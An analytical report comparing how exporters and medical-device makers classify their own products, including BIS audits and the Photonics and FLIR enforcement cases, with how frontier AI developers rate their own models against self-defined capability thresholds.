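# What export control self-classification errors suggest about developers rating their own AI risk

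## Who rates the danger of a product, and how the rating goes wrong

Self-classification is a producer's own decision about which legal or risk category its product belongs to. A US company that ships a pump abroad normally decides for itself which export code covers the pump. A European maker of bandages declares that its bandages belong in the lowest-risk class of medical devices. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI models have made similar decisions. They test a new model and decide whether it has crossed a level of dangerous ability that they defined beforehand. In all three fields, a producer that gives its product a high rating must then deal with licences, outside assessors or expensive safeguards, while a low rating brings much less of this.

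People who work in export control and device regulation have decades of experience with ratings that turned out wrong, while AI developers have about three years. The older record might help a reader judge how far to trust the AI ratings, but only if the reader knows how each system works and what its records leave out.

### Why producers get to decide

The simplest reason is volume. GAO's *Analysis of Data for Exports Regulated by the Department of Commerce* (2006), from the audit office of the US Congress, reports that under Commerce Department rules, about $1.2 billion of goods were exported with a licence in 2005 and $624 billion without one. Exporters had concluded that they needed no permission for most of that $624 billion. Medical devices pose the same problem. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites an estimate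 of 2 million kinds of device on the world market and counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, most of them small.

Producers also know their products best. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department body that runs US controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its guidance *Classify your item* tells exporters that self-classification takes a technical understanding of the item and some familiarity with the codes. An official starts without that technical understanding. Under BIS rules, even an exporter that asks the government to classify an item must submit precise specifications and either recommend a code, with reasons, or explain why it couldn't choose one. The government therefore relies largely on the producer's account.

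Prior review is also slow. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in the calendar year and took 62 days on average. BIS describes this as well within the 90-day statutory benchmark, while a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares it with 38 days in 2023 and calls the increase stark. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the licensing side of BIS had 217 posts in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, although the workload grew considerably over that period. In Europe, a shortage of approved assessors created bottlenecks when stricter device rules took effect in 2021, and the EU has since pushed the transition deadlines back to the end of 2027 or 2028.

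The case for letting AI developers rate their own models rests on what they know. The developer trained the model, has it before anyone else does, and employs many of the people who know how to test it. The volume of products to rate is a poor argument for self-rating in AI, because only a small number of companies build the models in question.

### The three systems

BIS's Commerce Control List covers sensitive dual-use goods, and each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 6A003, which covers certain cameras, the 6 stands for the broad category (sensors and lasers), the A for the product group (equipment) and the 003 for the particular entry. Items that fall under Commerce's export rules but match no entry are classified as EAR99. The International Trade Administration describes EAR99 goods as generally low-technology consumer products, and they usually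 need no licence unless the buyer, use or destination is restricted. An exporter can find the code by asking the manufacturer, working it out alone, or requesting an official ruling from BIS. A request can normally cover up to six items, and BIS's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets a deadline of 14 calendar days for the reply. Military items are on a separate State Department list, and a BIS ruling does not determine whether Commerce's or State's rules apply.

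The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into class I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). The manufacturer determines the class from the device's intended medical purpose and inherent risks. A device normally needs a CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that it meets EU requirements, before sale. For class IIa and above, the manufacturer must first involve a notified body, an organisation that a European state has designated to assess devices. Class I devices need no outside approval unless they are supplied sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments. The European Commission's *Factsheet for Class I Medical Devices* lists the manufacturer's steps: confirm that the product is a medical device, confirm that it belongs in class I, assemble the technical file with a clinical evaluation, sign a declaration of conformity,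 register the device and affix the mark. The regulation's stated reason for not requiring outside approval is that class I devices carry little risk to the body. This reasoning is circular, because the manufacturer decides whether its device is class I.

AI developers also write the categories. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it says further safeguards become necessary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High for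 models that could widen existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open new ones. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training who want to make and use chemical or biological weapons. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but developers still set the thresholds themselves.

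Developers run increasingly demanding tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual sequence. The first test compares the new model with an older one that the developer already considered safe. If the result is inconclusive, testers check the model for specific skills that an attacker would struggle without, such as competent laboratory work. In the most demanding test, novices attempt a simulated version of the attack's core steps with or without the model's help, and testers compare the two groups' results.

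In all three systems, a low rating tends to remove the review that might have caught the mistake. An exporter who classifies a product as EAR99 usually files no licence application, so no licensing officer looks at it. A device in basic class I never reaches a notified body. An AI model that looks weak on the easier comparison may never go through the more demanding simulation.

### Four kinds of error

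A company can misclassify a product by honest mistake. For example, a pump maker might copy the export code from last year's paperwork after BIS has changed the entry. If this leaves the pump in a less strictly controlled category than the rules require, it is under-classified, but the same mistake could as easily have put it in too strict a category.

A motivated reading starts from a rule that really is unclear, and Rule 11, the European classification rule for software, has left room for such readings. Suppose a company sells a phone app that flags irregular heartbeats. If the app supplies information for a diagnosis, the company needs a notified body. If it only keeps a record for the user, it can go in class I. The company's lawyers find the second reading persuasive. They aren't lying, but they would probably have read the same sentence differently if the class I reading had been the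 more expensive one.

Strategic under-classification goes further, because the producer chooses or engineers a low rating to escape the duties of the higher one. For example, a sensor maker might install a software lock that holds its product under the control limit, rate the product on its locked performance, and then email customers the key. If the maker instead designs the sensor so that it truly cannot exceed the limit, the low rating is correct. Real cases are seldom this clear, as the disputes over FLIR's thermal cameras illustrate. Part of the temptation is financial, since the expected penalty may be smaller than the cost of complying.

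Over-classification means putting a product in a stricter category than the rules or the evidence require. It also harms people, though they rarely know it. A small AI developer with no time to finish its biology tests might treat a modest model as though it had crossed the threshold, and so deny access to vaccine researchers who had a good use for it. An exporter that overrates a valve may wait two months for a licence it never needed.

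The first three of these kinds differ only in what people knew and wanted, so an outsider who has just the product and the code usually can't tell them apart.

### Wrong about the product, or wrong about the rule

Whatever the motive, the producer may have misjudged the product or the rule. For example, a camera maker might mismeasure its camera's resolution, or it might measure correctly but misunderstand "specially designed", a defined term that determines whether many parts and components count as controlled.

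Better measurement can fix errors about the product, but not errors about the rule. For those, someone with authority has to say what the rule means, and the authorities may disagree. In testimony to Congress in 2007, GAO reported that State and Commerce had still not settled which of them controlled certain sensitive items, and traced many of the disputes to the departments' differing interpretations of the regulations. According to the summary of that testimony, GAO's *Export Controls*, exporters end up deciding which restrictions apply to them when jurisdiction is unclear. It would be harsh to call all of those decisions mistakes.

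A medical device's risk class depends partly on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer states in the technical file. The manufacturer can therefore change the basis for the rating by rewording that statement, without changing the device.

Errors about the product are harder to tell apart from errors about the rule in AI ratings than in export classification. Errors about the product come largely from weak elicitation, meaning that testers do too little to bring out a model's full ability. A model tested without useful tools or well-made prompts will look less dangerous than it is, and METR found commitments on elicitation in only seven of the twelve frameworks. Errors about the rule come from phrases like "significantly help", which no instrument measures. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold,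 and that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is. A critic who disputes an AI rating may therefore be unable to tell whether the developer mismeasured the model or misapplied its own threshold.

Whether a rating is wrong can depend on how the level is defined, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) illustrates. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. Suppose Astra had later proved weaker than feared. Treating it as Critical would have been over-classification if the level requires demonstrated ability, but correct if it requires only that the ability can't be ruled out.

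### Why nobody can read an error rate off the enforcement files

Enforcement files cover only the errors that investigators found or that firms confessed. (Such a confession is called a voluntary self-disclosure, and it normally earns the firm a lower penalty.) The files often describe in detail how an error happened, including who picked the code, what the engineers had told them, and what a manager wrote in reply, but they are almost useless for estimating how common such errors are.

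BIS's enforcement figures for fiscal 2025 do not show how often exporters misclassify their products. The bureau completed 53 administrative cases, sent 455 warning letters and obtained 65 criminal convictions. Many of these had nothing to do with misclassification, and those convicted include a heroin trafficker and a man who filed false export papers for stolen vehicles. There is also no total from which to calculate an error rate, because exporters do not report most of their classifications to anyone. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, but BIS credits its own tougher enforcement, so the increase does not mean that violations rose by the same factor. One settlement, $95 million from the chip-design software company Cadence, accounts for most of the $108 million in administrative penalties.

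European records have been even less complete. In its evaluation of the device rules, the European Commission reports that before the current regulations the EU had no consolidated statistics on device safety, and that most incidents led to no regulatory measure, often because the authorities lacked the capacity to investigate.

A file of known cases can be badly misleading. As a hypothetical example, suppose exporters make 10,000 classifications in a year and get 1,000 of them wrong.

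| Kind of error | True number | Share that reaches the file | Cases in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake, rated too low | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Motivated reading | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Strategic under-classification | 100 | 6% | 6 |
| Over-classification | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |

Firms that discover an honest mistake sometimes disclose it. Firms that interpreted the rules in their own favor see nothing to disclose, and firms that misclassified deliberately hide it. Rating a product too high rarely breaks a rule, so nobody opens a case. If exporters got 10% of 10,000 decisions wrong, someone who studied only the recorded cases might find 60 errors, a rate of 0.6%. Five in six of those errors would look honest, when the true share is half, and exporters would seem never to rate too high. If honest firms became twice as willing to disclose the following year, the record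 would grow from 60 cases to 110, and newspapers would report a surge in violations even though exporters had made the same number of errors.

Estimating an error rate requires a random sample and an independent judge. In the invented example, a regulator could pick 400 of the 10,000 classifications at random and give the products to engineers who have no stake in the answer and have not seen the code the exporter assigned. The engineers would expect to find about 40 errors, and the estimated rate would normally fall between 7% and 13%. Audits that target suspicious firms will overstate the rate for the average firm, and a company that rechecks its own work will tend to repeat its misreading.

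The 400 products would include only about four cases of strategic under-classification, and nothing in their specifications would identify them as strategic, so a researcher studying motive would still need the enforcement files. Where the rule is unclear, the engineers will disagree, and the results should include how much. Sampling is hardly a problem for AI, because developers have published so few ratings that an outsider could in principle check every one. The outsider would need deep access to the models, as well as tests that the developer did not design.

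## How often US exporters choose the wrong export code

Nobody has published a random sample of the codes US exporters choose for dual-use products, so the share they get wrong is unknown. Government auditors have produced some partial figures. They once had a sample of official classifications checked, and they later counted products that firms had brought to the wrong department. Both exercises are more than twenty years old, and neither covers the ordinary case of a company that chooses a code on its own and ships the product.

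### Officials checking other officials

In 1999, Commerce Department auditors checked whether BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, classified products correctly when exporters asked it to. They gave Defense Department analysts 103 of its decisions to review, 100 of them picked at random. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Commerce Control List and Related Processes Should Be Improved* (2001), the analysts disagreed with five and couldn't judge another 20 because the case files held too little documentation. In two of the five, the analysts thought the product might be military and that the State Department should have decided. In the other three, they accepted that Commerce's list applied but chose a different code. BIS agreed that it had chosen the wrong code in one of those three cases.

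Defense disagreed with 5 of 83 decisions, or 6%, not counting the 20 undecided cases. With so few cases, the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 13%. The disagreement rate equals the error rate only if Defense was right every time.

The bigger problem is that the analysts checked officials, not exporters. Exporters might do worse, since BIS engineers classify products for a living and many shipping staff don't. They might also do better, because a large share of the products companies classify on their own are simple, while those they bring to BIS tend to be odd or ambiguous. The 6% figure is a reasonable guide to how often two expert offices differ over a moderately hard product, but it doesn't measure the exporters' error rate.

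Returned requests come closer to measuring exporters' own mistakes. A company that asks Commerce for a classification has normally already decided that its product falls under Commerce's rules. BIS reviewed 1,195 requests from the summer of 2000 and found that it had returned 32, just under 3%, because the products probably belonged on State's military list. In a 2002 audit, GAO examined 12,457 requests from fiscal 1998 to 2001. BIS had returned 89 as State-controlled and another 123 with advice to ask State, 1.7% in total. So among firms careful enough to ask, roughly 2 or 3 in 100 had chosen the wrong department or might well have. Neither count covers firms that chose the right department but the wrong Commerce code.

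BIS could also misjudge which department controlled a product. In 1996 the White House told it to consult State and Defense about products with military origins, after BIS had approved the release of a report on a Chinese rocket crash that State should have controlled. BIS consulted them on 40 of the 12,457 requests. GAO found 253 more that seemed to meet the bureau's own criteria for consultation, including the 212 that BIS had returned. In one case BIS gave a company a code for explosive detectors that let it export them to most countries without a licence. A competitor was losing ground because it sold the same devices under State's slower licensing system, so it told State. State then ruled that the detectors had been military items under its control. Commerce rejected GAO's findings and denied that it had misclassified any State-controlled products.

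An exporter in the detector company's position still had the wrong code after asking the government and receiving an answer. BIS later stated, in an interim final rule republished by Justia (2010), that exporters may not rely on its classifications as proof that Commerce's rules apply to a product.

The departments disagreed among themselves, which shows how much of the problem lay in the rules. When an exporter asked State which department controlled a product, State sought advice from Commerce and Defense, and according to GAO the two gave conflicting advice 35% of the time. A year earlier, the inspector general had reported that Commerce's BIS disagreed with State's final decision in only one of the 101 such cases completed in fiscal 2000. The figures differ partly because GAO counted conflicting advice while the inspector general counted disagreement with the final decision, and Commerce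 can advise one thing and then accept another. The inspector general's count also left out 110 cases that State had not yet closed. It may therefore have understated the disagreement, since BIS believed that a fair number of those cases were stuck because the departments disagreed.

The control lists made such disputes likely. The inspector general estimated that about 45 Commerce codes covered products that State's list could also be read as covering. For instance, Commerce's list included smoke bombs and weak tear gas, while State's covered chemical agents "including but not limited to" a series of named types. Some Commerce entries referred exporters to State's list without naming a category there, and in two cases State's list did not mention the product at all. BIS replied that the ambiguity in the tear gas example lay in State's wording, which the auditors largely accepted, but exporters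 still had to deal with that ambiguity.

### The exports no official looks at

Companies that ask for a ruling are a small and unusual group, partly because asking was slow. BIS had 14 days to reply but took a median of 39 in the years GAO studied. State took a median of 118 days to settle which department was in charge. Two companies told GAO that the delays had made them reluctant to ask State again.

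GAO analysed export declarations for 2005 and found that exporters had declared about $555 billion of goods as EAR99, out of $625 billion under Commerce's rules. These figures exclude exports to Canada and the few declarations still filed on paper. Exporters shipped 99.98% of the EAR99 goods, by value, without a licence. Most of these declarations were surely correct, because most exports are not sensitive. But if exporters had wrongly declared just 1% of the EAR99 goods, the mistakes would have covered about $5.5 billion of trade, nearly five times the value of all goods exported under a Commerce licence that year.

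BIS had access to the declarations and could have checked them for classification errors. An analyst could, for example, list shipments of advanced lasers declared as EAR99 and ask the makers for specifications. In June 2006 GAO reported that BIS did not routinely analyse unlicensed exports and had no measure of whether its controls worked. BIS officials said they had tried to develop such measures with other agencies but gave up for lack of cooperation. They relied instead on intelligence reports and meetings with industry. A senior official said there were no anecdotal signs of failure, but this is weak evidence because classification errors usually go unnoticed.

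Commerce disputed the June report, but by November its officials had agreed that export data would be useful for judging the system, and BIS was hiring analysts for a new Office of Technology Evaluation. That work does not appear to have produced a compliance rate for self-classified exports.

Later official figures count BIS's workload. GAO reported in 2025 that BIS processed 5,577 classification requests in fiscal 2013 and 3,700 in fiscal 2023, a fall of a third, while licence applications rose by half. These counts are consistent with exporters needing less help because the rules had become clearer, or with exporters becoming more willing to guess.

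BIS could produce a better figure from its own files. It asks firms requesting a ruling to propose a code, so it could compare each proposal with its ruling and publish how often they differ. It does not appear to have done so. The figure would cover only firms that request rulings, and they might propose codes more carefully, or more optimistically, than they would when shipping without one. Still, BIS could repeat the calculation every year with little effort, and the results would show which parts of the list confuse people most.

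*Avoiding the Misclassification Mess*, a lawyers' commentary on the legal news site JD Supra, reports that an acting head of State's export control office counted nearly 600 voluntary self-disclosures in one year, and that the vast majority involved wrongly classified hardware or technical data. This suggests that misclassification is common among the violations that firms find and admit, but the count, like other enforcement records, gives no error rate. The disclosures also concern State's military controls, as does the RTX case, rather than the dual-use list.

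### Photonics and the lasers declared as EAR99

In December 2014 Photonics Industries, a laser maker on Long Island, New York, shipped 25 picosecond lasers to China in three batches and tried to ship eight more. The company classified them as EAR99 in its paperwork and declared that no licence was required. But the lasers fell under 6A005.b.6.b, an entry that the US controls for national security reasons, and each shipment to China needed a licence. Photonics had not asked BIS for a ruling. It settled the case in May 2021 for $350,000, as the law firm Baker Botts reports in *Product Misclassification Results In Laser Manufacturer Settling With BIS*.

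This case seems to involve more than a misread technical entry. According to BIS's *Charging Letter* (2021), Photonics also had its shipping agent file export declarations that named Hong Kong as the final destination and a Hong Kong freight company as the recipient. Photonics knew the lasers were going to a customer in Shenzhen, in mainland China. The company said the customer had requested the false entry.

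If Photonics sincerely believed the lasers were EAR99, it had little licensing reason to hide where they were going, because EAR99 goods could normally go to China without a licence. The false entry therefore makes an honest mistake harder to believe, but doesn't rule it out. The customer may have had other reasons for requesting it, such as import taxes, and Photonics may have agreed because it wanted the sale, without connecting the request to the export code.

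In 2016 Photonics sent another laser to Sichuan University, which was on the US Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. This time EAR99 was the right code, but the company still broke the law because it had not checked the buyer. It already knew that BIS was investigating the earlier shipments, yet it had no procedure for screening customers. A company running a deliberate scheme would probably have been more careful by then, so the 2016 sale suggests a badly run export office. Most plausibly, the company classified the earlier shipments carelessly, and somebody knew that their stated destination was false.

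BIS did not have to decide between these readings. It charged Photonics with exporting, or trying to export, without a licence, but not with a knowing violation or a false statement. BIS wrote that Photonics "purportedly mistakenly" classified the lasers as EAR99. The law firm Baker Botts leaves out "purportedly" in its summary, so anyone who built a dataset of export errors from law firm summaries would count this as an honest mistake.

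The false destination would also have hidden these 25 from the kind of data check that GAO had recommended. An analyst searching the declarations for lasers sent to mainland China as EAR99 would have missed them, because the declarations listed Hong Kong as the destination.

### How hard the task is, judged by machines

Researchers can also study how hard it is to choose a code by giving a language model hundreds of products and scoring its answers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, began testing this approach in *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* (2026), giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 some sample questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations. The researchers were looking for patterns in the model's behaviour and reported no accuracy rate, so the study doesn't show how often the model picks the wrong code, let alone how often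 exporters do.

The model did well on several tasks that people find difficult. It combined an entry on the control list with definitions from another part of the regulations. It identified an Nvidia AI accelerator board from a photograph alone. It recognised an ASML chipmaking machine as controlled from its name, even though a researcher had mistyped the model number, and it converted units correctly. In another case, it worked out the type of product from a physical description of some of the components.

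Its main weakness was that the questions supplied only the relevant measurements. In one answer, the model used as a hint the match between the figures in the product description and the thresholds in a particular entry. Exporters rarely get such help. A real laser data sheet may list dozens of measurements, and the hard part is often knowing which ones matter under the regulations. IAPS therefore recommends testing models on manufacturers' data sheets and other documents like those BIS receives, with plenty of irrelevant material left in, and concentrating on rare and ambiguous products.

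IAPS also argues that the acceptable number of errors is zero, and that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so a model saves labour only if it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer. Nobody has published how reliable licensing officers are. The nearest thing to a benchmark is the 1999 exercise, in which one department disputed about 6% of the decisions it could judge. If IAPS is right about checking, an auditor verifying 400 exporters' codes must in effect classify 400 products from scratch, which may help explain why nobody has done such an audit.

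*ATLAS* (2025) tested models on a related task, assigning the US tariff codes that determine import duties. Its own model got the full code right 40% of the time. That result is over a year old, and newer models may well do much better. Tariff codes also follow a different logic from export codes, so the 40% figure can't be applied to export classification. Accuracy is easier to study for tariff codes because US Customs publishes its rulings in a searchable database, which researchers can use as an answer key, while BIS keeps its classifications confidential.

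For now, developers of such tools tend to keep people involved. *Assisted Export Control Compliance (AECC)*, a project at the US national laboratory PNNL, uses several AI agents to help specialists decide whether a product meets the specifications of any entry on Commerce's list.

### Encryption and the move away from prior review

Encryption products come closest to a natural experiment in self-classification, because the US used to review many of them before export and then largely stopped. They probably accounted for about 40% of all classification requests in fiscal 2000, when the inspector general counted 2,049 requests excluding encryption products and GAO counted 3,411 in total.

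Before 2010, companies generally had to submit such products for a technical review and wait 30 days before exporting them widely. A June 2010 BIS rule ended this requirement for most consumer products and many less sensitive business ones. A company could instead register with BIS, classify these products itself and send the government a yearly list of them. BIS abolished the registration in September 2016. In March 2021 it dropped the yearly list for most mass-market products. It also allowed makers of some mass-market chips and software toolkits to classify them without prior review, as long as they reported them annually. More sensitive products, including certain network equipment and code-breaking tools, still need an official classification first.

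The yearly lists are an unusual government record of how companies classified individual products, giving each one's name, model, maker and export code. An official could check a random sample, but would have to ask the makers for specifications because the entries contain too little technical detail to verify the codes. Neither BIS nor anyone else seems to have published such a check after any of the three rule changes, so there is no way to tell whether companies classified encryption less accurately once prior review ended. The 2021 rule also made the lists less complete.

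A classification error by the maker of an encryption product can spread to other companies, because BIS allows other exporters to rely on the maker's published classification without filing a request or report of their own. If the maker of a widely used security program chooses the wrong code, every distributor that relies on the classification on its website will ship under the same wrong code.

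## FLIR's thermal cameras: three routes to a lower rating

FLIR Systems, a thermal camera maker in Oregon, settled two cases with BIS over how it had obtained lighter controls for its products. In April 2021 it admitted giving officials misleading information when it sought a civilian classification for a new sensor. In February 2026 the company, renamed Teledyne FLIR after a takeover, admitted that it had miscalculated the US content of some foreign-made cameras and had negotiated a fee partly to bring another camera under a legal limit.

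FLIR asked the government to classify the sensor, and it used the right codes for the American parts in its foreign cameras. It never picked the wrong code for a product from the control list, so an auditor who checked only the codes would probably have found nothing wrong.

### The handshake that never worked

An uncooled focal plane array is the heat-sensing chip in many thermal cameras. In 2012 the US government generally treated these chips as military items and put them on the State Department's list. FLIR had a new chip, designed to fit the camera socket of a mobile phone, and wanted it to fall under the Commerce Department's lighter rules.

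According to BIS's *Settlement Agreement* (2021), officials told FLIR from the earliest meetings, in November 2012, that they worried buyers would adapt the sensor for thermal weapon sights. FLIR replied that it had developed a "handshake", an encrypted check that let the sensor run only with FLIR's own camera electronics. It said the sensor would be "effectively useless" without them. The Defense Department wanted to be sure that nobody could get around the handshake and asked for details. In March 2013 FLIR sent a white paper that described the feature as though it already existed, and in April it filed its formal application. In October BIS asked FLIR to verify that it had designed the sensor to run only with its own electronics, and a senior member of FLIR's trade compliance staff confirmed this.

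On 4 December 2013 the State Department ruled that the sensor FLIR had described fell under Commerce's rules. The government had never before officially accepted such a sensor as a civilian item. FLIR never got the handshake to work, so the sensor it had described did not exist, and the cameras it went on to make contained a version without the handshake.

FLIR also misled officials about what the sensor was for. It wrote in its application that it had designed the sensor "specifically for insertion into commercial smartphones", and put "commercial-only focus" in bold. But its staff had been discussing other markets in internal presentations since at least December 2012. In September 2013, while officials were still considering the application, FLIR took a pre-production camera to a defence trade show in London, where it worked with a Norwegian defence customer. After the ruling, it made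 its first sale of cameras with the new sensor to that customer, for use in tiny reconnaissance drones.

The phone market may well have prompted the design, but the application was misleading because FLIR presented phones as the only market while planning for others. FLIR did not disclose those plans even when officials asked what would keep the sensor out of military products.

### What officials could have tested in 2013

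BIS asked FLIR to confirm that the handshake existed. It could instead have asked for a sensor and had a government laboratory connect it to another company's electronics and try to get a picture. Success would have disproved FLIR's claim, though failure would have proved less, because a determined buyer might spend months on the problem. FLIR had a pre-production camera by September 2013, so officials could probably have run this test before they ruled in December. In March there may have been nothing to test, but they could have asked for design documents and treated the handshake as a plan until FLIR produced a working one. After the ruling, an official could have bought a finished camera and taken it apart.

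BIS does not mention anyone requesting a sample or say what the compliance employee who gave the October confirmation knew about the engineering. Compliance staff often depend on what engineers tell them, so the confirmation may have added little to the white paper. AI developers also cite safeguards when they rate a model's risk as low, and a reviewer of such a rating can ask for the same kind of test.

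A laboratory could not have tested FLIR's claim about smartphones, because a sensor's intended market, like a medical device's intended purpose, is something the producer states. In 2013 the best evidence against the claim was in FLIR's own presentations, so a reviewer would have needed access to those or the luck to meet FLIR's staff at the London show. After the ruling, checking the claim would have been much easier, because anyone who asked for a list of the sensor's first buyers would have seen the Norwegian order.

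Under BIS's rules, a company's statements to the government remain in effect, so FLIR also had to report in writing as soon as it learned that a material fact had changed. According to its quarterly report to investors, FLIR first notified the State Department of possible violations in May 2017, almost three and a half years after the ruling. It completed that disclosure in August and also sent one to BIS.

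### The classification survived

In December 2018 the government reviewed the 2013 ruling and upheld it, despite what BIS called "continued concerns" about FLIR's original presentations. So in the government's final view, FLIR had not under-classified its sensor, even though it had obtained the rating partly by describing a safeguard it hadn't built.

BIS gave no reasons for this outcome. The sensor's specifications may have justified the civilian category on their own. The agencies had examined its technical characteristics and performance in 2013, and those would have been much the same with or without a handshake. Or officials may have been reluctant to put a product back under military rules five years after releasing it. BIS could also restrict risky sales without changing a classification. In June 2017 it told FLIR that the company would need licences to sell certain thermal products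 to many Chinese customers, because BIS feared that buyers would divert them. BIS has not linked that step to the sensor.

Officials had asked about safeguards so often that the handshake must have mattered to some of them, but we can't tell from what BIS has published whether they would have refused FLIR without it. A researcher would have to leave this case out of a count of wrong classifications, even though it is a prominent example of a misleading application.

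BIS charged FLIR with two counts of misrepresentation. A company can violate the export rules without shipping anything, as the law firm Thompson Hine points out in *Commerce Issues Fine for Misrepresentations Made in CJ Request* (2021). BIS called the violation "egregious" in its press release, *FLIR Systems Resolves Allegations of Misrepresentations made to BIS* (2021). The penalty was $307,922, about an hour and a half of FLIR's revenue at its reported rate for the third quarter of 2020.

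BIS also required two comprehensive internal audits of FLIR's compliance with the export rules, one covering at least the year before the settlement and one at least the year after, with the results going to BIS. The audits seem to have missed a problem or failed to get it fixed. In the *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, which settled the 2026 case, BIS found that FLIR's Shanghai affiliate had failed to keep records that a licence required from May 2020 to July 2023. That period covers nearly all of both audit years. The lapse concerned a single camera worth $1,000, so auditors working from a sample could easily have overlooked it.

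In 2018 the State Department had required outside scrutiny of FLIR in a separate case over technical data, licence management and other failings. Under the department's *Consent Agreement*, FLIR had to appoint a compliance officer, approved by State, with full access to its staff and records. The officer's duties included monitoring how the company classified military items. FLIR also had to hire outside consultants, again approved by State, for two audits. BIS asked for less in 2021, although that case was about FLIR giving officials inaccurate information.

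### The 25% rule

The 2026 settlement covers 19 violations and carries a $1 million penalty. Nine of the violations don't involve classification. One is for the Shanghai affiliate's missing records, and the other eight are for 2024 shipments to a Hong Kong address that BIS had added to its Entity List that June, when it began listing addresses without company names. An employee noticed the problem in February 2025.

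The remaining ten charges concerned whether a camera made in Europe fell under US export rules at all. Nine cover exports from Sweden to China in 2017 and 2018, and one covers the fee. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that the company disclosed all 19 violations itself. BIS mentions disclosures about the miscalculated cameras and the Hong Kong shipments, but does not specifically mention one about the fee.

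US export rules can apply to foreign products that contain American parts. According to BIS's *De minimis U.S. content*, a foreign-made product is generally exempt if controlled US parts make up 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for a few countries under the tightest restrictions, and some sensitive parts have no allowance. A Swedish-made thermal camera like FLIR's needs a US licence to go to China if controlled US parts make up 26% of its value, but not if they make up 24%. Sweden's own export rules may still apply.

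The exporter does this calculation alone. Under BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, it counts only US parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination. It divides the fair market price of those parts by that of the finished product and multiplies by 100. These prices are usually what the manufacturer paid for the parts and what the customer pays for the product. If affiliated companies sell to each other at reduced prices, the exporter must use the price an unaffiliated customer would pay.

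A company can therefore lower the percentage by leaving something out of the US content or by raising the price of the finished product, and FLIR did both, on different cameras.

In this invented example, a Swedish factory makes a thermal camera that sells for $3,800. It contains an American camera unit worth $1,000, made up of a $600 sensor, $250 of electronics and housing, and a $150 lens.

| Calculation | US content | Product price | US share | Licence apparently needed for China? |
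|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $1,000 | $3,800 | 26.3% | Yes |
| Lens left out | $850 | $3,800 | 22.4% | No |
| Only the sensor counted | $600 | $3,800 | 15.8% | No |
| $300 fee added to the price | $1,000 | $4,100 | 24.4% | No |

The camera is the same in every row.

### The missing lens and circuit board

FLIR shipped "camera kits" from the United States to Sweden, each containing a sensor, an electronics board and some mechanical parts. BIS regards such a kit as a camera because the sensor and electronics together can produce a signal when powered. FLIR exported the kits under the camera code, but when its staff calculated the US share of the finished Swedish cameras, they counted only the sensor.

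FLIR also shipped camera cores, which are more complete units with a housing and sometimes a lens. Its staff left the lens out when they valued these cores. They reasoned that the lens wasn't controlled content because a lens shipped alone is EAR99. BIS's position is that a core exported with its lens is one product, and that the exporter must value all of it.

FLIR's reasoning about the lens has some logic, since the rule does exclude uncontrolled parts. But the current guidelines require an exporter to consider each US item in the form in which the foreign manufacturer received it, and the Swedish factory received a core with a lens attached. FLIR knew what it was shipping but misread the rule for valuing it.

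BIS treated these as mistakes. Both favoured FLIR, which might suggest that self-interest influenced its reading of the rules, but this is weak evidence because errors that disadvantage a company rarely lead to charges.

FLIR found the problem in 2018 while reviewing how it classified certain cameras, and disclosed it to BIS. By then it had been using the wrong calculation for at least five years. BIS brought charges over only nine exports, all from 2017 and 2018, so the charges may cover only a small part of what FLIR shipped based on that calculation.

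An outside reviewer could have caught the error with the kits as early as 2013 by comparing two sets of FLIR's documents. The company treated the kit as a camera in its export paperwork but valued it as a sensor in its calculations. Comparing them would have taken little engineering knowledge and no laboratory. The error with the lens would have been harder to catch, because a reviewer who shared FLIR's reading of the rule would have approved the calculation. The reviewer would have had to know BIS's interpretation or ask for it.

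BIS reviews some of these calculations in advance. A company that wants to use the 25% rule for technology, meaning technical know-how, must first send BIS a one-time report explaining how it valued the foreign technology, and may go ahead if BIS doesn't object within 30 days. Companies that make physical goods such as cameras don't have to report anything. The rule also requires companies to document their method and keep it on file, but that requirement mentions only software and technology. If the reporting duty had covered hardware, FLIR would have had to explain its method to BIS before relying on it, and an analyst might well have asked why the circuit board was missing.

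### The market collaboration fee

In 2018, the year FLIR found its valuation errors, it was working with a Chinese drone manufacturer on the Zenmuse XT2, a stabilised camera for civilian drones. The development team planned to produce the camera system in Europe, with an export-controlled American FLIR camera inside.

For the previous model, the drone maker had paid FLIR a share of the profit on each camera sold. For the XT2, the two companies negotiated a "market collaboration fee". BIS found that they had designed the fee in part to raise the camera's price until the controlled US content fell below 25%. It charged FLIR with evasion because the resulting calculation did not reflect a fair market price.

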